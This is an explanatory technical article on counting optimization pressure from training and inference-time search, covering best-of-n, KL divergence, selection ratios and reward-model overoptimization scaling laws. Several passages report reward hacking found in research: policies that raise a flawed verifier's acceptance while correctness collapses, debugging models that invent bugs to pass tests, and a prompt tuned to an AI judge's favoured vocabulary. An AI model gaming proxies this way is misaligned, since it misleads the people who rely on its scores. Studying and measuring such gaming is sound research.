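# Counting optimization pressure split between training and inference-time search

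## Proxies, training and search: what has to be counted

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process has selected an AI system's outputs for a high score. Developers usually can't measure what they want, such as a correct program or a helpful answer, on every output because it is too vague or would take too much work to measure, so they use a proxy score instead. They can optimize for this score when they train the model, and they or their users can do so again when they run the model and choose among its outputs.

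Suppose a developer trains a coding model on programming problems and rewards every program that passes the tests for its problem. The developer then deploys the model inside a wrapper that has it write 100 programs per request and submits the one that passes the most tests. The developer has now optimized against the tests twice, but an inspector who looks only at the deployment sees a choice among 100 programs, and one who reads only the training log sees a rise in the pass rate. If one program in 1,000 passed every test before this training and one in ten does afterwards, a batch of 100 contains a fully passing program 99.997% of the time. To do as well with the model from before the training, the wrapper would have to draw about 10,500 programs per request. Counting only the 100 programs drawn at deployment therefore gives a figure that is too low by a factor of about 105, and the training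 log doesn't record the search at all.

OpenAI built a system like this for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company made the model, o1-ioi, by training o1, its first reasoning model, further on hard programming problems. At the contest, the system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then chose up to 50 per problem to submit, ranking them by their results on the public tests, their errors on test inputs that the model had generated, and a learned scoring function. Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, show how much each step added. The original o1 was rated 1673, and the extra training raised this to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214.

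The contest scores also show that the selection left better programs in the pool. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 points on average, and the selected ones scored 213. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection, the system scored 362.

### The terms

A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Every count of optimization pressure starts from a base policy, and the count depends on which checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights) is used as that base. In the coding example, the base policy is the checkpoint from just before the training on tests. An analyst who started from the deployed checkpoint would count only the search.

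The true objective is what people want from the output, and the proxy is the measurable score that someone optimizes in its place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes proxies as lossy compression. Many behaviours map to the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn equal marks. Test suites have this fault. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, and examined incorrect patches that had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 47% had logic errors, and another 35% fixed the main case but missed edge cases. The stronger tests were still a proxy. For 53 of the 500 tasks, they required details specific to the reference solution, and the researchers had to correct them.

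Nobody can measure the true objective directly, so the "true score" in an experiment is always another check that is better than the proxy but takes more resources to run. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what that independent check measures and not to treat it as an oracle.

When no test suite exists, as with the helpfulness of an answer, developers train a reward model to score any output. They train it on human or synthetic judgements, often choices between two answers. The learned scoring function in o1-ioi played a similar role.

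Reinforcement learning from a reward works in rounds in which the policy writes outputs, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the weights. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n. The two methods are easy to combine. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers trained a model to write both programs and tests, then had it produce 16 of each per problem and kept the program that passed the most tests, though some of those tests can be wrong.

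Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use computation at inference time, but they need not be scored then. The scoring happened during training, when reinforcement learning made the kinds of steps that lead to rewarded answers more common. Search can also happen within a single output. OpenAI found that o3, the successor of o1, would often write a slow, simple program and compare its results with those of the faster program it was going to submit. o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 without a hand-built selection procedure. Someone counting samples would record each such output as one draw and miss the checking within it.

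In an agent loop, the model acts, its environment returns a result, and the model uses that result in its next step. The pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used this kind of loop on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Each round produced 40 candidate programs, and the prompt for the next round included the official judge's verdicts on earlier submissions. The system reached a gold-medal score of 439.28 within 2,000 generations. Such a loop repeatedly optimizes against a score while the model's weights stay fixed.

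### Goodhart's law

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* quotes the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This means that a score may track quality well across a model's ordinary outputs but badly among outputs picked for their high scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains the mildest version with a simple case in which the proxy equals true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. The top scorers score highly partly because of quality and partly because of lucky errors, in proportion to the variance of each. If the two variances are equal, every point of proxy gain brings half a point of true gain. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising.

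A decline in the true score requires a different kind of error. If longer answers were always better in the examples a reward model learned from, it will keep giving higher scores for length well past the range of those examples, where extra length no longer helps. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy score still rises while the true score falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may also do well on new examples, but only as measured by the proxy. Not every flaw in a proxy causes overoptimization. Wahi points out that a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so no amount of selection on it does harm.

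Training can produce the decline quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applied reinforcement learning against a verifier, an automatic checker, that accepted some wrong answers. At the starting checkpoint, 56.2% of accepted answers were already wrong. Over a run that sampled only 320 responses, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions.

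The damage can also be invisible in the pass rate. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), training debugging models on unit tests alone made them pass more tests, but also taught them to report bugs in correct code and rewrite more than necessary. These models changed 7 to 15 lines on average, while models with an additional reward for small, verified edits changed about 3 and had a similar pass rate.

On the search side, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew at least 200 programs per task from a range of models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. They then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on the programs that passed the benchmark's standard tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong. Drawing more programs does not lower the chance that a passing one is wrong, so some weak models could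 not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, with any number of draws.

### Distance in nats and bits

To compare a push from training with a push from search, one needs a quantity that both of them change. The usual choice is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability. For a coin that someone has moved from 50/50 to 90/10, the sum is:

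0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Moving the coin from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. The order of the two distributions matters, since moving the coin back to 50/50 gives 0.51 nats. Counts of optimization pressure put the optimized policy first and the base policy second.

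If someone draws from a policy until an output lands in a chosen set, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands there, as OpenAI notes. Accepting one output in two gives a divergence of 1 bit, and accepting one in 1,000 gives about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. The imaginary coding system almost always submits a program that passes every test. Its divergence from the deployed checkpoint, where one program in ten passes, is 2.3 nats. Its divergence from the checkpoint before the training on tests is 6.9 nats, provided that the training changed how often passing programs appear but not their relative frequencies.

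KL divergence increases when a policy moves in any direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways that raise neither the proxy score nor the true one, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. A KL value is therefore evidence of pressure on a proxy only when considered alongside the proxy score.

### Compute, and why it is a different quantity

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^25. Training compute is the FLOP spent making a model's weights, including the FLOP spent generating the outputs it learns from during reinforcement learning. Inference compute is the FLOP spent running the model.

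Before late 2024, developers raised capability mainly by enlarging training runs. Reasoning models moved much of the effort to inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) recounts that OpenAI announced o1 with two charts, which showed accuracy on a mathematics test rising with reinforcement learning compute and with compute spent on each question. OpenAI later demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Training also affects inference compute, because heavy reinforcement learning tends to make models write longer answers. Lambert reports that this extra length correlates strongly with better results.

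Several laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (the EU AI Act's threshold) or 10^26 FLOP, or to the developers of such models. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore describes current compute governance as governance of training, even though repeated sampling and longer reasoning can now use as much compute as a small training run.

The optimization pressure on a proxy is different from the capability gained from an amount of compute. The pressure affects whether a high score still means what it meant before anyone optimized for it. Capability is what the system can do, whether useful or harmful. Both are described with logarithms, so they are easy to confuse, but the scales do not convert. Accepting one output in ten always amounts to 2.3 nats of selection, whereas a tenfold increase in FLOP has no fixed value in nats.

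A system can use a lot of compute under little proxy pressure. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, may take 10^26 FLOP before any reward model or test suite is used to select outputs. At inference, a user can have a model answer the same question 1,000 times and take the most common answer. This multiplies the compute by 1,000 without a scorer, unless one counts agreement as the proxy.

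Strong optimization can also take little compute. Gao and colleagues used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, small even in 2022, and ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, which comes to about 10 nats by a formula that depends only on n. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning had begun to lower the true score by roughly that point. If answers are 200 tokens (word fragments) long, the reward model has 3 billion parameters and each token takes the usual two FLOP per parameter, a rough estimate of the compute is 10^17 FLOP per prompt, eight orders of magnitude below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

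A proxy can fail with even less compute than this. Wahi reports that, in a production system, a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision in identifying defects did not change. The revision changed no weights and required no extra samples at inference, so it would not have shown up in a training log or a sample count.

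## Measuring the pressure from one source

Counting optimization pressure requires choosing a base policy to count from, the proxy whose scores were used for selection, and a unit. The two figures for the imaginary coding system, 2.3 and 6.9 nats, differed only because they were counted from different base policies. Changing the proxy or the unit can alter the figure just as much.

### The base policy and the proxy

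Most experiments count pressure from the checkpoint just before the optimization under study. Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a finished model that already follows instructions. Their count excludes any reinforcement learning its developer did. That suits their aim of seeing how far one can optimize this model against a new reward model, but measuring the total pressure on the model's answers requires starting earlier.

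Measuring from an earlier model, however, also counts divergence that has little to do with selection by a reward model. A model fresh from pretraining may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so much of the divergence between it and a finished chat model comes from learning to answer at all.

The base policy also includes more than weights. Wahi defines it as a fixed model together with a fixed baseline prompt, so changing the prompt creates a new policy. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the outputs are, matters too, because an analyst who samples the base policy at temperature 1 and the deployed policy at 0.5 will record a divergence even if the weights are identical and nobody scored any outputs.

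Optimization pressure is measured relative to a particular score, so each of the three signals that o1-ioi used to rank its programs has its own count. Selecting on one score raises another only to the extent that the two are correlated. If two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, a selection that raises the first by three standard deviations raises the second by 1.5 on average.

### Four units

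Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the oldest of the units in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. The share depends on what would happen without optimization. For a language model, the base policy provides that baseline and the proxy ranks the outcomes.

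Applied to single outputs, this measure averages 1.44 bits even when nothing has been optimized, because an ordinary draw sometimes lands in the top tenth by luck. The selection ratio avoids this offset by comparing averages. It is the n for which best-of-n from the base policy would match the average proxy score reached. An unoptimized policy has a ratio of 1, or 0 bits, and a ratio of 1,000 is about 10 bits.

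In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader complained that the measure doesn't refer to the number of trials. Another imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. The measure can never assign this AI more than one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. That would be absurd for a measure of effort, but it is acceptable for a measure of pressure on a proxy, because what matters is how unusual the chosen output's score is, and effort can be counted separately in FLOP. A more practical weakness is that the selection ratio becomes sensitive to small differences in score when the proxy has a ceiling. The coding system's pass rate of 99.997% corresponds to about 10,500 draws from the checkpoint before training, while a pass rate of 99% would correspond to about 4,600. A difference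 of about one percentage point therefore more than doubles the ratio.

KL divergence measures changes across the whole output distribution, including those that don't raise the proxy score. It is also an average, so it can stay small even when a few extreme outputs become much more likely. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives a score of 10,000 to an output with a base probability of one in a billion, while ordinary outputs score about 0. A trained policy that produces this output 1% of the time has an average score of 100. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. Best-of-n would need about ten million draws per prompt to reach the same average score.

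Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the danger is general when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with no more true value than the base policy, despite a KL penalty during training. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the result matters more for future proxies than for those models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, suggest replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large probability ratios. At its extreme, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. For the billion-to-one output, that ratio is ten million, which gives 16 nats, compared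 with 0.15 under KL.

The gain in average proxy score is the most direct unit, since the optimizer was raising that score. But its scale is arbitrary. Wahi warns against comparing the gap between proxy and true score across unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and Gao and colleagues had to shift every reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the base policy's scores removes the arbitrary scale, but determining how rare such a score was also requires knowing the shape of the distribution.

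FLOP measure the computation done, regardless of how the scores affected the result. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Choosing the best of 12,500 answers amounts to 8.4 nats. One more nat would have taken about 2.7 times as many answers.

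### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n is the only common method whose KL divergence can be calculated from n alone. The derivation assigns each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. If no two outputs tie, the rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed with density 1, so a tenth of draws rank above 0.9 and a hundredth above 0.99.

The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base density is 1, this is also the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under the new distribution:

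KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du

The last integral equals −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result doesn't depend on the policy or the proxy, and for large n it is almost exactly ln n − 1. Drawing only from the top 1/n of outputs would give ln n. The best of n draws gives about one nat less because it sometimes falls below the top 1/n.

| n | Selection ratio in bits (log₂ n) | KL in nats | KL in bits | Chance of outscoring a fresh base draw |
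|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), because each of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 draws multiplies the compute by 60 and adds about 4 nats.

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-64 can't make any output more than 64 times as likely as it was, however much the proxy overrates it. Training has no comparable cap on a single output. This difference is why Zhang and colleagues find that best-of-n stays under control with heavy-tailed scores where training with a KL limit may not.

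### When the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Once n is moderately large, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, so raising n further changes almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

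The formula's accuracy depends on the winning output's base probability, p. The formula is close when n times p is far below 1, so that the same output rarely turns up twice, but its error can be arbitrarily large when n times p is far above 1. Long answers to open questions usually have n times p far below 1. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at n of about 20 with Gemma 9B, a small Google model.

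Tied scores have the same effect as repeated outputs. Every program that passes a test suite gets the same full score, so selection can't distinguish between them. For the imaginary coding system's 10,500 draws, the formula gives 8.3 nats, but the divergence can't exceed 6.9 nats, the divergence of a policy that always passes.

Beirami and colleagues also provide a correction for repeated outputs. Whoever runs the search can record the base probability p of each winning output and average

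ln[(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p]

This is close to ln n when the winner was very rare and levels off at ln(1/p) when it was common. It is still an upper bound, and can be up to one nat too high for rare winners. The full estimator removes most of that excess. Published comparisons that used the old formula therefore overstated the KL of best-of-n and made it look less efficient than it was.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of how policies earn reward that true quality doesn't justify, is more careful and treats the formula as an upper bound. It concludes that the pressure is the same for all its reward models at a given n. Strictly, only the upper bound is the same, and the pressure is equal only if repeated outputs and ties are rare for every reward model.

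### The 2022 scaling laws

Most later measurements follow the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment. Plotting true quality against optimization pressure takes more human judgements than anyone could afford, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier work on instruction following. For each pair of answers, the gold model marked the one it scored higher. They used 100,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, holding back 10% for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

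They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold score of that policy to zero. The gold score then follows

- for best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. Each combination of method and proxy has its own α and β. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which is 4 nats or roughly n = 150.

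The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, where the curve still fitted. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small amounts of optimization, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all sizes and only β changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance at any size. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold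 score was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In theory, retraining the reward model with fresh judgements helps more. If k rounds each cover an equal part of d and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd ln k.

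One example behind the averages is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The policy's best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the curves describe how far a small model's scores differ from a larger model's. The researchers name the gap between labels and human intent as the main thing their set-up leaves out. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

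Later experiments support the general shape. Coste and colleagues reproduced the results qualitatively with open models and added errors to 25% of the labels, since human annotators often disagree about that much. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their experiments, the gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This law fitted their data with an R² of 97% to 99%, both for best-of-n and for a second method that reweights outputs by their score.

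Their proof also shows where the square root comes from. If scores are normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ, then for any t > 0, a policy at a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K). Quadrupling K therefore only doubles the maximum gain the bound allows.

### Why KL cannot compare training with search

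Comparing a method's gain with the same bound shows how efficiently the method uses its KL divergence. In best-of-n, almost all the divergence goes into raising the score. Best-of-4 raises a normally distributed score by 1.03 standard deviations, against a maximum of 1.13, and best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24, against a maximum of 3.44.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Best-of-n only reweights outputs that the starting policy already produces, whereas each training step starts where the last one ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a training run raises a normally distributed proxy score by three standard deviations and moves the policy by 50 nats. In principle,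 4.5 nats would have been enough, and best-of-n needs fewer than 6. Someone who compared only the KL figures would conclude that training had applied about ten times as much pressure as best-of-n, even though both raised the proxy score by the same amount.

OpenAI had made the same point about WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions using a web browser. Its best-of-64 version, at 3.2 nats, did better than its reinforcement learning version, perhaps in part because it could visit many more websites. Best-of-n improves more per nat at small KL budgets. At large ones, reinforcement learning takes much less compute, because the number of draws best-of-n needs grows exponentially with the KL budget.

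When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. But reinforcement learning initially needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold score, and later peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score is therefore the better common measure, though not an exact one. Expressing it as a selection ratio also removes its dependence on the reward model's arbitrary scale. KL remains useful for following a single method, where it gave clean curves and consistent peaks.

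### Searches without a formula

An analyst can compute the selection ratio without a formula for the search, using only base samples, the proxy and the search's results on the same prompts.

The analyst first draws N outputs per prompt from the base policy, scores them and sorts them. For any n up to N, the expected score of best-of-n is the average of the top scores in all possible subsets of n outputs. The analyst doesn't need to list the subsets, because the output in place i from the bottom has the top score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four outputs and n = 2, the best output has the top score in three of the six pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* applies this method to 256 outputs per prompt. Repeating the calculation for each n gives a curve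 of expected score against n. The analyst then runs the search and finds the n at which the curve reaches the search's average score.

This matters for beam search because the number of samples is a poor guide to the pressure it applies. Beam search extends several partial outputs at a time and drops the ones that score badly, and tree search does the same but can return to branches it left. Beirami and colleagues note that a blockwise version of best-of-n, which selects after every block of text, generally reaches similar results with a tenth of the samples. A search that picks the best of four continuations at each of ten blocks generates as much text as four complete answers. But KL divergence adds up over the steps, so it can be as high as ten times the 0.64 nats of best-of-four, or 6.4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with n of about 1,600. Scores for half-finished answers are unreliable,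 so the real pressure on the final score may be much lower and has to be found from the measured ratio.

The pressure from evolutionary search is harder to judge from its settings. The model varies and combines the best outputs so far, then repeats this with the new winners. With 20 generations of 50 candidates each, a plain count gives 1,000 draws. Treating each generation as an independent best-of-50 on top of the last would give 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. A successful search may fall anywhere between these figures, and one that gets stuck may not match best-of-1,000.

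If an agent makes independent attempts until one passes a check, the divergence is again ln(1/w), where w is the chance that a single attempt passes. Beirami and colleagues showed that the analyst can estimate this divergence without knowing w. If the agent passes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate. It is 0 for a pass on the first attempt, 1.5 nats on the third and 2.6 nats on the eighth. Averaging the estimate over a log of tasks gives the pressure from retries. The estimate fails if the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts, or if it reads the error messages and changes its approach, as in the Olympiad pipeline that put the judge's verdicts into the next prompt. In those cases the analyst has to return to the base samples.

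Retries also show that the same FLOP can produce different amounts of pressure. An agent with a pass rate of 1 in 64 makes 64 attempts on average, the same work as best-of-64. Its divergence is 4.2 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64, because it never returns an output below the threshold.

A high selection ratio doesn't always come from selection on the proxy. A reasoning model that thinks for longer may pass more tests because it writes better programs, even if no test score guided its thinking. Its selection ratio would still be high when measured against the same model with a short reasoning budget. An analyst can check for this by running the same search with the scores shuffled among the candidates. Any gain that remains did not come from selection on that proxy. If a model runs a set of tests during its reasoning and revises its program in response, shuffling the test results should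 remove much of the gain. Pressure from earlier reinforcement learning shows up only when the count starts from an earlier checkpoint.

### Sampling without a scorer

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a soft form of best-of-n that shows the scorer's role clearly. The method draws N outputs and picks one at random, with chances proportional to e^(β × score). This β is a search setting, unrelated to the β in the scaling laws. When it is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. If two candidates differ by one point, the method picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1.

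At β = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its score. Since each candidate came from the base policy, the returned output has exactly the base policy's distribution for any N. The KL divergence is 0, the expected proxy score doesn't change, and the selection ratio is 1, but the FLOP still increase by a factor of N. Raising β above zero adds pressure on the proxy without changing the compute used to generate the candidates.

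However, the scorer may be outside the system. A user who reruns a request until the tests pass is running a retry search, even though the developer's logs contain only single, unselected answers. Likewise, when OpenAI dropped o1-ioi's selection step and raised the submission limit, the pressure came from the contest judge's tests instead of OpenAI's own ranking.

### When the tail is too rare to sample

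Estimates of the selection ratio get worse as the ratio approaches N, the number of base samples per prompt. In the estimate for best-of-n, the top-scoring output has a weight of n/N. With N = 256, it supplies a quarter of the estimate at n = 64 and all of it at n = 256. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but the estimate can't be computed from the samples when n is greater than N.

A strongly trained policy can easily go past that point. Wahi points out that a language model gives some probability to every sequence its decoding rules allow, so a new behaviour is rarely impossible under the base policy. It may still be too unlikely to find in any practical number of draws, in which case the analyst can set only a lower limit on the trained policy's distance from the base. If 10,000 base samples contain no passing output, the base pass rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence,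 so a policy that always passes is at least 8.1 nats away.

Extending the curve beyond the samples is risky. Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores well up to n = 60,000, but they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and their fits came out too low at high KL. The selection ratio depends on the proxy curve. If its tail is heavy, a single unsampled output could change the answer completely.

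An analyst who has both sets of weights can also measure a trained policy's KL divergence by averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio over outputs sampled from that policy. This doesn't depend on finding rare outputs by luck, but KL is still a weak way to compare methods. Coste and colleagues found the plain average too noisy and instead used half the average of the squared logarithm, which is accurate only when the two policies are close. Most of their reinforcement learning runs stayed below 150 on that scale. If they applied the formula to whole answers, a value of 150 means the true divergence was at most √300, or about 17 nats.

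## Adding training pressure and inference pressure together

The imaginary coding system ended up 2.3 nats from its deployed checkpoint and 6.9 nats from the checkpoint before the training on tests. One might expect the training to account for the other 4.6 nats, and a comparison of the two checkpoints to show it. But the KL divergence between them is small. Training raised the share of passing programs from one in 1,000 to one in ten, so the sum is:

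0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37

Adding 0.37 to 2.3 gives 2.7 nats, well under half the true figure. The sum is too low because a KL divergence averages over everything the trained policy writes, and nine-tenths of its programs still fail. Training made passing programs 100 times as likely, which is 4.6 nats, and barely changed the probability of failing ones. The search then submits only passing programs, so the 4.6 nats apply to nearly every output a user sees.

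### How the divergences combine

Call the base policy p₀, the trained policy p₁, and the distribution of outputs after searching with the trained policy q. Here p₀ is the checkpoint from just before the training under study. Write E_q for an average over outputs drawn from q. Multiplying and dividing by p₁ inside the logarithm splits the total divergence in two:

KL(q‖p₀) = E_q[ln(q/p₁)] + E_q[ln(p₁/p₀)] = KL(q‖p₁) + E_q[ln(p₁/p₀)]

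This holds for any training method and any search. The first term is the divergence the search adds to the deployed policy. The last term measures how much training had already favoured the outputs the search selects. It would equal the divergence from training, KL(p₁‖p₀), if the average were taken over p₁ instead of q.

The size of the gap is easy to work out when training has an exact solution. A common training goal is to maximize the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for that goal multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Then ln(p₁/p₀) = r/β − ln Z. Averaging this over p₁ gives KL(p₁‖p₀), and averaging it over q gives the last term of the identity. The constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other,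 which leaves:

KL(q‖p₀) = KL(q‖p₁) + KL(p₁‖p₀) + (E_q[r] − E_p₁[r])/β

The extra term is the reward gained by searching, divided by β. It is positive whenever the search raises the proxy used in training, so adding the two divergences undercounts the total. In the coding example, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training multiplied the odds of a pass by 111, so 1/β is ln 111, or 4.71. Searching raises the pass rate from 0.1 to almost 1, a gain of about 0.9, so the extra term is 0.9 × 4.71, which is the missing 4.2 nats.

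The same undercount can arise within training. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies runs that periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. If every round reaches its exact solution, T rounds at penalty strength β are equivalent to one round at β/T. Suppose scores are normally distributed and each round raises the average by one standard deviation, moving the policy 0.5 nats from that round's reference. After three rounds, the average has risen by three standard deviations and the policy is 4.5 nats from its starting point, but the three per-round distances add up to only 1.5 nats. Developers have good reason to refresh the reference, since the method averaged 46.6% on five mathematics benchmarks when they did and 33.0% with a fixed reference. A log that records only the distance from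 the latest reference leaves out most of the pressure from such a run.

### Three worked cases

The selection ratio, which the analyst finds by comparing average proxy scores, may be easier to combine. If training is worth best-of-16 and the search is best-of-64, the whole system may be worth best-of-1,024 (16 × 64), depending on how training changed the spread of scores.

Suppose a developer trains a model until a single draw has exactly the distribution of best-of-16 from the base policy, and users then take the best of 64 draws. Each of those 64 is distributed like the best of 16 base draws, so the final output is distributed like the best of 16 × 64 = 1,024. This follows because a draw from the trained policy falls below rank u with probability u¹⁶, and all 64 do so with probability u¹⁰²⁴. Since the selection ratios multiply, the bits add, with 4 from training and 6 from inference making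 10. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same multiplication rule to build up large selections from small ones.

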